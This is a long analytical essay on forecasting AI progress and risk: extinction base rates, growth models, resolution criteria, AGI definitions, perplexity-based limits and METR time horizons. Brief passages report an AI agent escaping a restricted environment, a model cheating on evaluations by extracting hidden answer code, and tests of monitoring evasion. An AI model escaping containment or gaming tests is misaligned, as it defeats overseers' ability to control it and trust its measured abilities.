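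Survival is likely under any low rate of extinction per invention. If each invention had a 1% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving 81 of them. If the chance were one in a million, survival would have been practically certain. Humanity's survival is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely under the one-in-a-million rate as under the 1% rate.

At a 20% chance of extinction per invention, however, the chance of surviving all 81 would have been about 1 in 70 million. For any rate above 5.5%, it would have been below 1%, and this limit doesn't depend on a prior. A person who gives AI a 20% chance of causing extinction therefore cannot be treating it as a typical threatening invention. They need a reason to think that AI is different, such as its ability to act on its own, and their forecast depends almost entirely on that reason.

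The count depends on judgement as much as the prior does. Freitas-Groff also tried grouping inventions that made one another obsolete, which leaves nine categories and raises the estimate to 5%. A third way of counting leaves about seven and gives 6.3%.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A further objection to all such counts is that they can't include an invention or disaster that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to count it. Statisticians call this kind of distortion an observation selection effect.

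Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have wiped out life, because only survivors can observe the record. In one of their examples, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption in the first period, 50 have one and survive, and 450 die. Of the 550 left, only one in eleven has had an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate the survivors observe.

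Others have tried to measure the effect. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes were above 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. At 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have had about a one-in-ten chance. The researchers then tested how these limits would change if science takes a long time to develop, so that any scientists must find a long history behind them. When science could develop by chance at any time, the limits moved by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species to produce scientists would mostly have done so early and would have a short history. The distortion becomes serious only if early science is close to impossible.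 They find that implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. The volcano example leaves out how unlikely long survival is on such a planet. Only about 0.25% of those planets would still have life after ten periods, compared with about 43% if eruptions came in one period out of eleven. A long history of survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. According to Thomas, this exactly offsets the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, because once an observer knows how many eruptions there have been, the fact that none was fatal shows only how deadly eruptions are.

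Thomas adds a thought experiment in which Jill lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's geological record and concludes that deadly eruptions are rare, and nobody would accuse her of survivorship bias. Jack lives on Earth and has read the same record. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and that doesn't seem to be evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill can trust the record, he can too. This last step is the weak point because, as Thomas acknowledges, philosophers disagree about how to treat evidence about who and where one is.

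The dispute over whether survivors are a biased sample matters less for AI than one might expect. Even on the view of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the long record of human survival needs little correction. But the record covers only dangers that our ancestors faced, so two hundred thousand years without AI cannot show that AI is safe. Newer dangers can carry a higher risk. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was, on his estimate, more than four times the highest natural rate that the record allows.

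### Economic growth as a precedent

Forecasters also have plenty of past data for predicting how fast advanced AI would change the world, but the forecast again depends on where the data starts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, while growth in the world economy has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years.

Robin Hanson describes the longer history of economic growth as a series of modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a roughly constant percentage growth rate. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* predicted that the economy, then doubling every 15 years, might switch within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. A later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, found that each mode had grown about a hundred times faster than the one before. Growth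 a hundred times faster would cut a 15-year doubling time to about 55 days, so the paper describes doubling times "measured in days, not years", and a new mode within a century. It says that the record "weakly suggests" this, which is about right because three modes contain only two transitions and the forecast changed a lot between versions.

There may also have been no separate modes. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the industrial era's short length and fast growth fit either a new mode or one continuous acceleration. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a single model of continuous acceleration to world output. Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043, a rate at which the economy would double about every two years and eight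 months.

The obvious objection is that the model has already failed, because growth has not accelerated for well over a century. Roodman replies in an article for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns also ended, each with a burst of innovation such as the Enlightenment, though he allows that this one may be different. That reply is weak on its own, because it could be made about a slowdown of any length.

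Davidson has a better answer, because it explains both the accelerating growth before about 1880 and the steady growth since with one mechanism. On this account, for most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output, so growth kept speeding up. Then, from around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. New ideas also become harder to find, so it took an exponentially growing number of people to keep growth steady.

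*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether AI could restore the loop and push growth in the world economy above 30% a year by 2100. If AI can do the work of people, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output without waiting for the population to grow. Davidson also argues that readers who distrust all such models should give some probability to another change in growth, because growth has changed greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands. The report, written for Open Philanthropy, concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain.

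The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the dramatic results depend on an assumption that, if changed slightly, gives a very different outcome. Suppose machines do all the work and output is proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of capital. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles the output, and growth continues at a constant rate. If α is slightly below 1, each new machine adds less than the last, and growth slows. If α is slightly above 1, growth speeds up without limit. Nobody can measure α accurately enough to know whether it will be above or below 1 in an economy that does not exist yet.

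The objection is a good one against forecasts of infinite growth but much weaker against forecasts of very fast growth. In the simplest version of the model, with α at 0.9, the growth rate halves each time capital increases a thousandfold, so an economy that began at 30% a year would still be growing at 15% after the first such increase. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would replace human labour completely enough to start the process, and economic history has no data on that. If some essential tasks still needed people, those tasks would hold back the rest of the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

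Growth history is a weak guide to the size of AI's effect, but it does correct the common mistake of treating the last 150 years as a neutral default. A forecaster who extends that period's trend into a future with AGI assumes that human population will keep limiting growth after machines can do human work.

### Counted classes and single analogies

Two transitions between growth modes are hardly a reference class, and many arguments about AI rely on a single comparison. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* uses regulation as an example. Cigarettes might do more harm than good, and governments regulate them, so governments should also regulate AI, which might do more harm than good too. The conclusion follows only if AI resembles cigarettes in whatever respect justifies regulating cigarettes, and the analogy itself does not show that it does.

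Matthew Barnett thinks that people concerned about AI risk hold their favourite analogies to too low a standard. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, he complains that they present comparisons with chimpanzees or aliens as arguments and give readers the impression that these comparisons rest on a detailed model of AI. They readily find the flaw in comparing AI with Google Maps. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, pointed out that a programmer decides what Google Maps should do and writes the code, whereas developers do not produce modern AI systems that way. Barnett accepts this, but asks why the chimpanzee comparison should escape the same scrutiny. Developers train AI systems on human writing and choose which ones to release, and nothing similar happened when humans evolved alongside chimpanzees.

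James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways in which superhuman AI could go wrong and pairs each with historical cases in which something similar caused serious harm. The first is an imbalance of power, in which a smarter and better organised newcomer remakes a place to suit itself and the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the change. Miller aims to show that worries about AI extend familiar patterns and are not mere fantasy.

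Miller's catalogue can refute the claim that a more capable group could never take control from a less capable one, because a single counterexample is enough. But Miller chose the cases because they went badly, and later agreed with a reader that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defence. Without these, the catalogue can't show how often similar situations end in disaster. Its thirteen disasters could be out of 26 such situations, which would be alarming, or out of 13,000, which would be reassuring, and we couldn't tell which by adding more disasters.

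Although its numbers are rough, Freitas-Groff's method has the main advantage over Miller's that it must count every case in a class, including the apes that exterminated no other species and the inventions that killed nobody. It also gives people something specific to argue about. Someone who thinks chimpanzees are irrelevant to AI can remove the apes from the spreadsheet and see the estimate rise eightfold.

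Comparing similar events that had different outcomes can sometimes show which conditions make an outcome more likely. According to Freitas-Groff, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, the figure was 11% to 26%. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that powerful AI would be more dangerous if it arrived suddenly than if it arrived gradually. This comparison is better evidence than a single extinction, but it covers only a few continents with different climates, and African animals had far longer to adapt to humans than anyone expects humans to have to adapt to AI.

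## Criteria fixed in advance

People who argue about AI often decide what a new model's results prove only after seeing them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues observe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that public debates about AI rarely end in "precise, falsifiable forecasts". People who disagree can avoid this by agreeing on resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance that specify which observation will settle a question and who decides.

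Choosing evidence after seeing the results can make luck look meaningful. Suppose two people follow 20 independent measures of AI progress, and each measure has a 5% chance of a surprising jump in any year through luck alone. The chance that at least one jumps in a given year is 64%. If one does, the person who expects rapid progress can cite it, while the sceptic can cite the measures that behaved normally. If they had agreed in January on a single measure, a jump in it would have been much better evidence, because luck would produce one only once in twenty years on average.

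### What a good criterion needs

Researchers can score a forecast only if its wording makes clear what would count as the event happening, as Lehner, Michelson and colleagues note in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). Tetlock's forecasters had to predict whether the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, would finish at or above 9,500 on 30 September 2011. Anyone could check the answer that day from an undisputed figure. They also had to predict whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea. That question needs a named judge, because forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a coastguard officer's death in a scuffle with fishermen counted.

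A criterion must also bear on the dispute, so one side must think the outcome much more likely than the other does. This requirement often conflicts with the others. For example, the price of a chip is easy to check but provides little evidence about whether people will keep control of AI. The claim that "AI has become dangerous" is more relevant to that dispute, but it is impossible to check.

Forecasters can often make a vague claim more specific. For example, "AI will be doing real science by 2028" could become "By 31 December 2028, at least three of five named journal editors will agree that an AI system chose the question, did the work and wrote the paper for an article they published." The disputants might still argue about whether this is real science, but they would do so before knowing which side the definition would favour.

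### The same rule for history

The rule also applies to past cases. Suppose two people want to know how often governments restricted a dangerous technology before it did great harm. In this invented example, twelve technologies clearly belong in the count, and governments acted in time on four of them. Eight more are borderline, and governments acted in time on four of those. Both people could defend each of their choices about the borderline cases, even if one admits only the four successes and gets 8 out of 16 (50%) while the other admits only the four failures and gets 4 out of 16 (25%).

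If they must either exclude all the borderline cases or include them all, the answer can only be 33% or 40%. They could also write down a rule for inclusion and ask someone with no stake in the result to apply it. The rule should define what counts as one case, since regrouping the inventions changed Freitas-Groff's estimate about tenfold.

Fixing criteria in advance protects less well against bias than registering an experiment in advance, because people already know how famous cases turned out. They may write a rule that excludes nuclear weapons without admitting to themselves why. Sempere partly addressed this by taking technologies from a list that others had compiled for another purpose.

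### Definitions of AGI that disagree

Forecasts of AGI depend on criteria more than most forecasts do, because no instrument can detect AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to have a human do it.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed several hundred experts, known as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's test for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. For the forecast, AGI exists once more than half of the panellists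 agree that it does.

Forecasters in the same institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead predicted whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Relying on his judgment avoids a long definition, but forecasters have to predict his opinions as well as the technology. Some forecasts ran to 2100, when Bostrom would be 127, so such a question also needs a substitute judge.

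In 2031, a company might sell a system that beats nine out of ten professionals on 93% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation. The system could not do the other 7% and would cost three times as much as a person. The company might also have a successor that does every cognitive task as well as any human at half the cost, but use it only for its own research.

| Test | The system on sale | The unreleased successor |
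|---|---|---|
| Davidson's definition | Not AGI, because it costs too much and cannot do some tasks | AGI |
| The panel's two-part test | AGI, if most panellists agree | Not AGI, because nobody can buy it |
| Bostrom's affirmation | AGI if Bostrom says so | AGI if Bostrom learns of it and says so |

Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still give different dates for AGI. Neither definition is better for every purpose. A labour ministry needs to know the price, since few employers would replace a worker with something three times as expensive. Someone worried that AI will speed up AI research should care most about the successor, which the panel's test doesn't cover.

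Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. They put the chance of transformative AI by then, defined as a year in which world output grew by more than 15%, at only 3.8%. When they were asked about the same growth by 2100 with no mention of AI, their answer fell to 3%, although a longer period cannot make an event less likely. Some of them seem to have responded to the label rather than the criterion.

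### When a later vote decides the answer

The panel's first report confused a vote with the event the vote was meant to settle. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes every human software engineer. The report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

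But the question was what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in December 2030. The answer is a share of the vote, not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose two panellists, Anna and Ben, both expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. Anna thinks there is only a 5% chance of that, but expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't happen. Ben thinks there is a 25% chance, and expects only 4% to choose it wrongly. Their expected vote shares are:

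- **Anna:** 5% × 80% + 95% × 20% = 23%
- **Ben:** 25% × 80% + 75% × 4% = 23%

Anna and Ben give the same answer, although Ben thinks rapid progress is five times as likely. The panel scores these answers by squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average they expect. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 20% for Anna and 4% for Ben.

One reader of the report noticed the problem, and another worked out its consequences. The institute then corrected the text to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot recover the probabilities, and nobody knows how many respondents misread the question, though at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The question was easy to misread because it ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios.

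Asking which scenario "best" matches reality caused a further difficulty, because panellists had no option slower than the slow scenario. One critic gave even that scenario, in which household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, less than a one in a thousand chance of coming true by 2030. Someone who agreed would still have to expect most panellists to choose it.

The institute had a good reason for using a vote. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and nobody could score the forecasts without an agreed way to settle the question. The critic who worked through the mathematics suggested asking panellists for their own probability of rapid progress as well as a forecast of the vote, although only the forecast of the vote can be scored. Asking what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid would also show how far each panellist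 trusts the other members.

The panel's later question about AGI avoids the original error because panellists estimate the probability that more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. But the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the answers under a heading stating that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with no mention of the vote. A footnote on the same page defines AGI as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile. The imaginary system on sale in 2031 could pass the main text's test but not the footnote's.

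### A test can fall without settling anything

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, in a paper of the same name, when the best score was 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 used tools, which may account for part of the gain, but the gain is still large.

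The dispute about AGI continues. People who expect it soon can point to how quickly the score rose, while sceptics can point out that every question in the exam has a known answer and that Fable 5.2 still fell short in Hong's tests on real work. The exam's creators had anticipated this in their paper, which said that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself show that AI could do research autonomously or that AGI had arrived.

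The exam had clear rules and an observable result, but most people who argue about AGI had not said how a score of 70% would change their views. If a sceptic had written in 2025 that such a score by the end of 2026 would double their odds on AGI by 2035, they would now have to double those odds or explain why not.

Tests also have ceilings unrelated to ability. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The outcome of a bet on whether AI would reach 95% would therefore have depended on the quality of the questions rather than on AI's ability.

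### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI would advance fairly smoothly or in sudden leaps. In 2021 they looked for an event to which they gave different probabilities, and chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to do this by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

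In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky had won, but the result is only weak evidence about which of them understands AI better. If their figures were exactly 8% and 16%, the gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. An observer who had been undecided between them should move to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky, and one who had given Yudkowsky's view 20% should move to 33%. Moving someone from 10% to 90% requires multiplying the odds by 81, which would take more than six independent results of this strength, all favouring the same view.

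If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1, and moved the undecided observer to just 52%. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so a failure could hardly distinguish between their views. Observers would have learned far more from an event to which one man gave 5% and the other 80%, since its occurrence would have multiplied the odds by 16.

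Christiano also wrote down beforehand how he would respond to losing. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and Yudkowsky would receive one "bit" of credit, which is a doubling of the odds. Few people who argue about AI make such commitments, and this one makes the wager more useful than its small effect on the odds suggests.

The exact wording of the criteria also mattered. The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest, required developers to release their AI as open source before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky declined to forecast whether anyone would meet that requirement, because it had nothing to do with AI's capabilities. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had released its system, so their results would have counted as failures under that rule.

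### Criteria that trigger action

Some criteria determine what people will do. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which AI abilities would be unacceptable without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test in which novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps with and without an AI model, and the developer measures how much the model helps.

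Agreeing beforehand matters even more here, because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to reinterpret the rule. The tests also have to stay hard enough to show what a model can't do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the models' abilities fall below some limit. Once a model passes every available test, the company can no longer show this, even if the model is safe.

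On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes limits that would change over time, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment, and said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

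Their suggested measure was perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

**L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)**

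where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options, so a lower figure is better.

OpenAI measured this on text that its models had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, those are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

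### What perplexity measures and what it misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he found serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, among other things. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

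| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the measure. A company could alter its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report. A limit on loss would also give even an honest company a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers did not intend, so the limit might make AI more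 dangerous.

These are strong objections to using loss alone, but OpenAI is right that loss has several properties a threshold needs. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong the pretrained model will be. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computation would not capture. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

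Kaplan remarks that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability. A model with a very low loss is therefore probably powerful, and falling below the limit is a good reason to stop and check, but a loss above the limit is no evidence that a model is weak. Kaplan would add a measure of ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If crossing the limit on any one of these measures triggered a review, a company could not avoid it by making its loss look worse.

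But the added measures also need fixed criteria. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's index has already shifted from 166 to 169, so a limit of 168 could allow the same model one month and forbid it the next. An agreement would have to specify one version of the index for use throughout.

It is also unclear where a limit on loss should lie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If that is right, even a precise limit such as 0.70 gives only a vague indication of how dangerous a model is. Altman and Brockman sensibly answer that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But that makes the monitoring test the real criterion, and somebody still has to define it.

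Developers may have little time to do so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken about two years and nine months at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

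Outsiders cannot check this. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, and Anthropic uses different text and different units, so nobody can compare the two companies' losses directly. Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify the figures or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounted to no limits at all. If outside auditors worked inside the companies, as Kaplan suggested, someone other than the developer would at least judge whether a model met the criterion.

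## Trend extrapolation and expert judgement, compared by their scores

Once people agree on what would settle a question, anyone can score their forecasts. Forecasts of AI over the next few years come mainly from extrapolating trends or from the judgement of experts and skilled forecasters. By late 2026, enough of these forecasts could be checked against outcomes to compare the two methods, though nearly all concerned events only a few years ahead.

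### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters rely on growth in the time horizon more than on any other trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour.

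METR measured how long the tasks take by having people with relevant expertise attempt them, and paid extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, according to a review on emptysqua.re. It then gives the same tasks to AI models, with no time limit.

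Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

**1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and β is 1. The model then completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only one hour.

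METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight trend line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. That 1,500-fold increase in six years is about ten and a half doublings, or one every seven months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Estimates for individual models changed a good deal. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

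### One starting point, three projections

On 8 May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Extending that figure at each of METR's doubling times gives very different dates:

| Doubling time | Models used to fit it | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 8 hours | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
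|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 20 hours | September 2026 | October 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 11 hours | November 2026 | May 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 7 hours | January 2027 | June 2029 |

These projections assume that 80% horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizons METR used to fit the trend, and that Mythos Preview was not unusually far ahead when METR measured it. They also assume that whatever drove past growth will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, however, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, because developers cannot keep raising that share at the same rate.

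Less obviously, the extrapolation also assumes that a tenfold increase in task length is equally hard at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025. Models therefore crossed this easy stretch during the years that the faster doubling times cover, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

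The longest tasks are also the least well measured. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original set for having just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

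An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the dates in the table by only about three and a half months at the fastest growth rate and eight at the slowest. By comparison, choosing the wrong growth rate shifts the dates in the last column by up to 20 months.

Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

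Despite these problems, the trend has often predicted progress better than arguments for departing from it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was a little over two hours. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reports that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

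The next error was in the other direction. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she forecast 24 hours to allow for the recent faster pace continuing. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after the previous record-holder, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour estimate was weaker evidence of a jump than it looked.

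### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check most of the answers, but real work often lacks both features. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

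The gap looks very large in data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a 26.7-hour estimate of the best 80% horizon on 1 September with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own research tasks. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

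However, the 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and even the fastest projection in the table would not reach that level until February 2027. The companies' figures also cover tasks that may fail for reasons unrelated to length, which is one of the objections Naam answers. If 15% of real tasks are impossible because an instruction is wrong or a file is missing, a model has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. If β is 1, this reduces its 80% horizon by 75% but its 50% horizon by only about 30%.

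A less demanding threshold gives a better picture of AI at work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Such large differences between kinds of work make any single horizon hard to interpret. For a company deciding which jobs to hand over to AI, the breakdown by task is more useful than the average.

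### A model with feedback

The AI Futures Project tries to use trends like these to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. Its main milestone for programming is the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The main inputs in the December 2025 version are the current time horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon an automated coder would need. The needed horizon is mostly a guess, because there is no data on what length of benchmark task corresponds to replacing an engineer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised these inputs in April (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because newly tested models had continued the fast recent trend. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need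 from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

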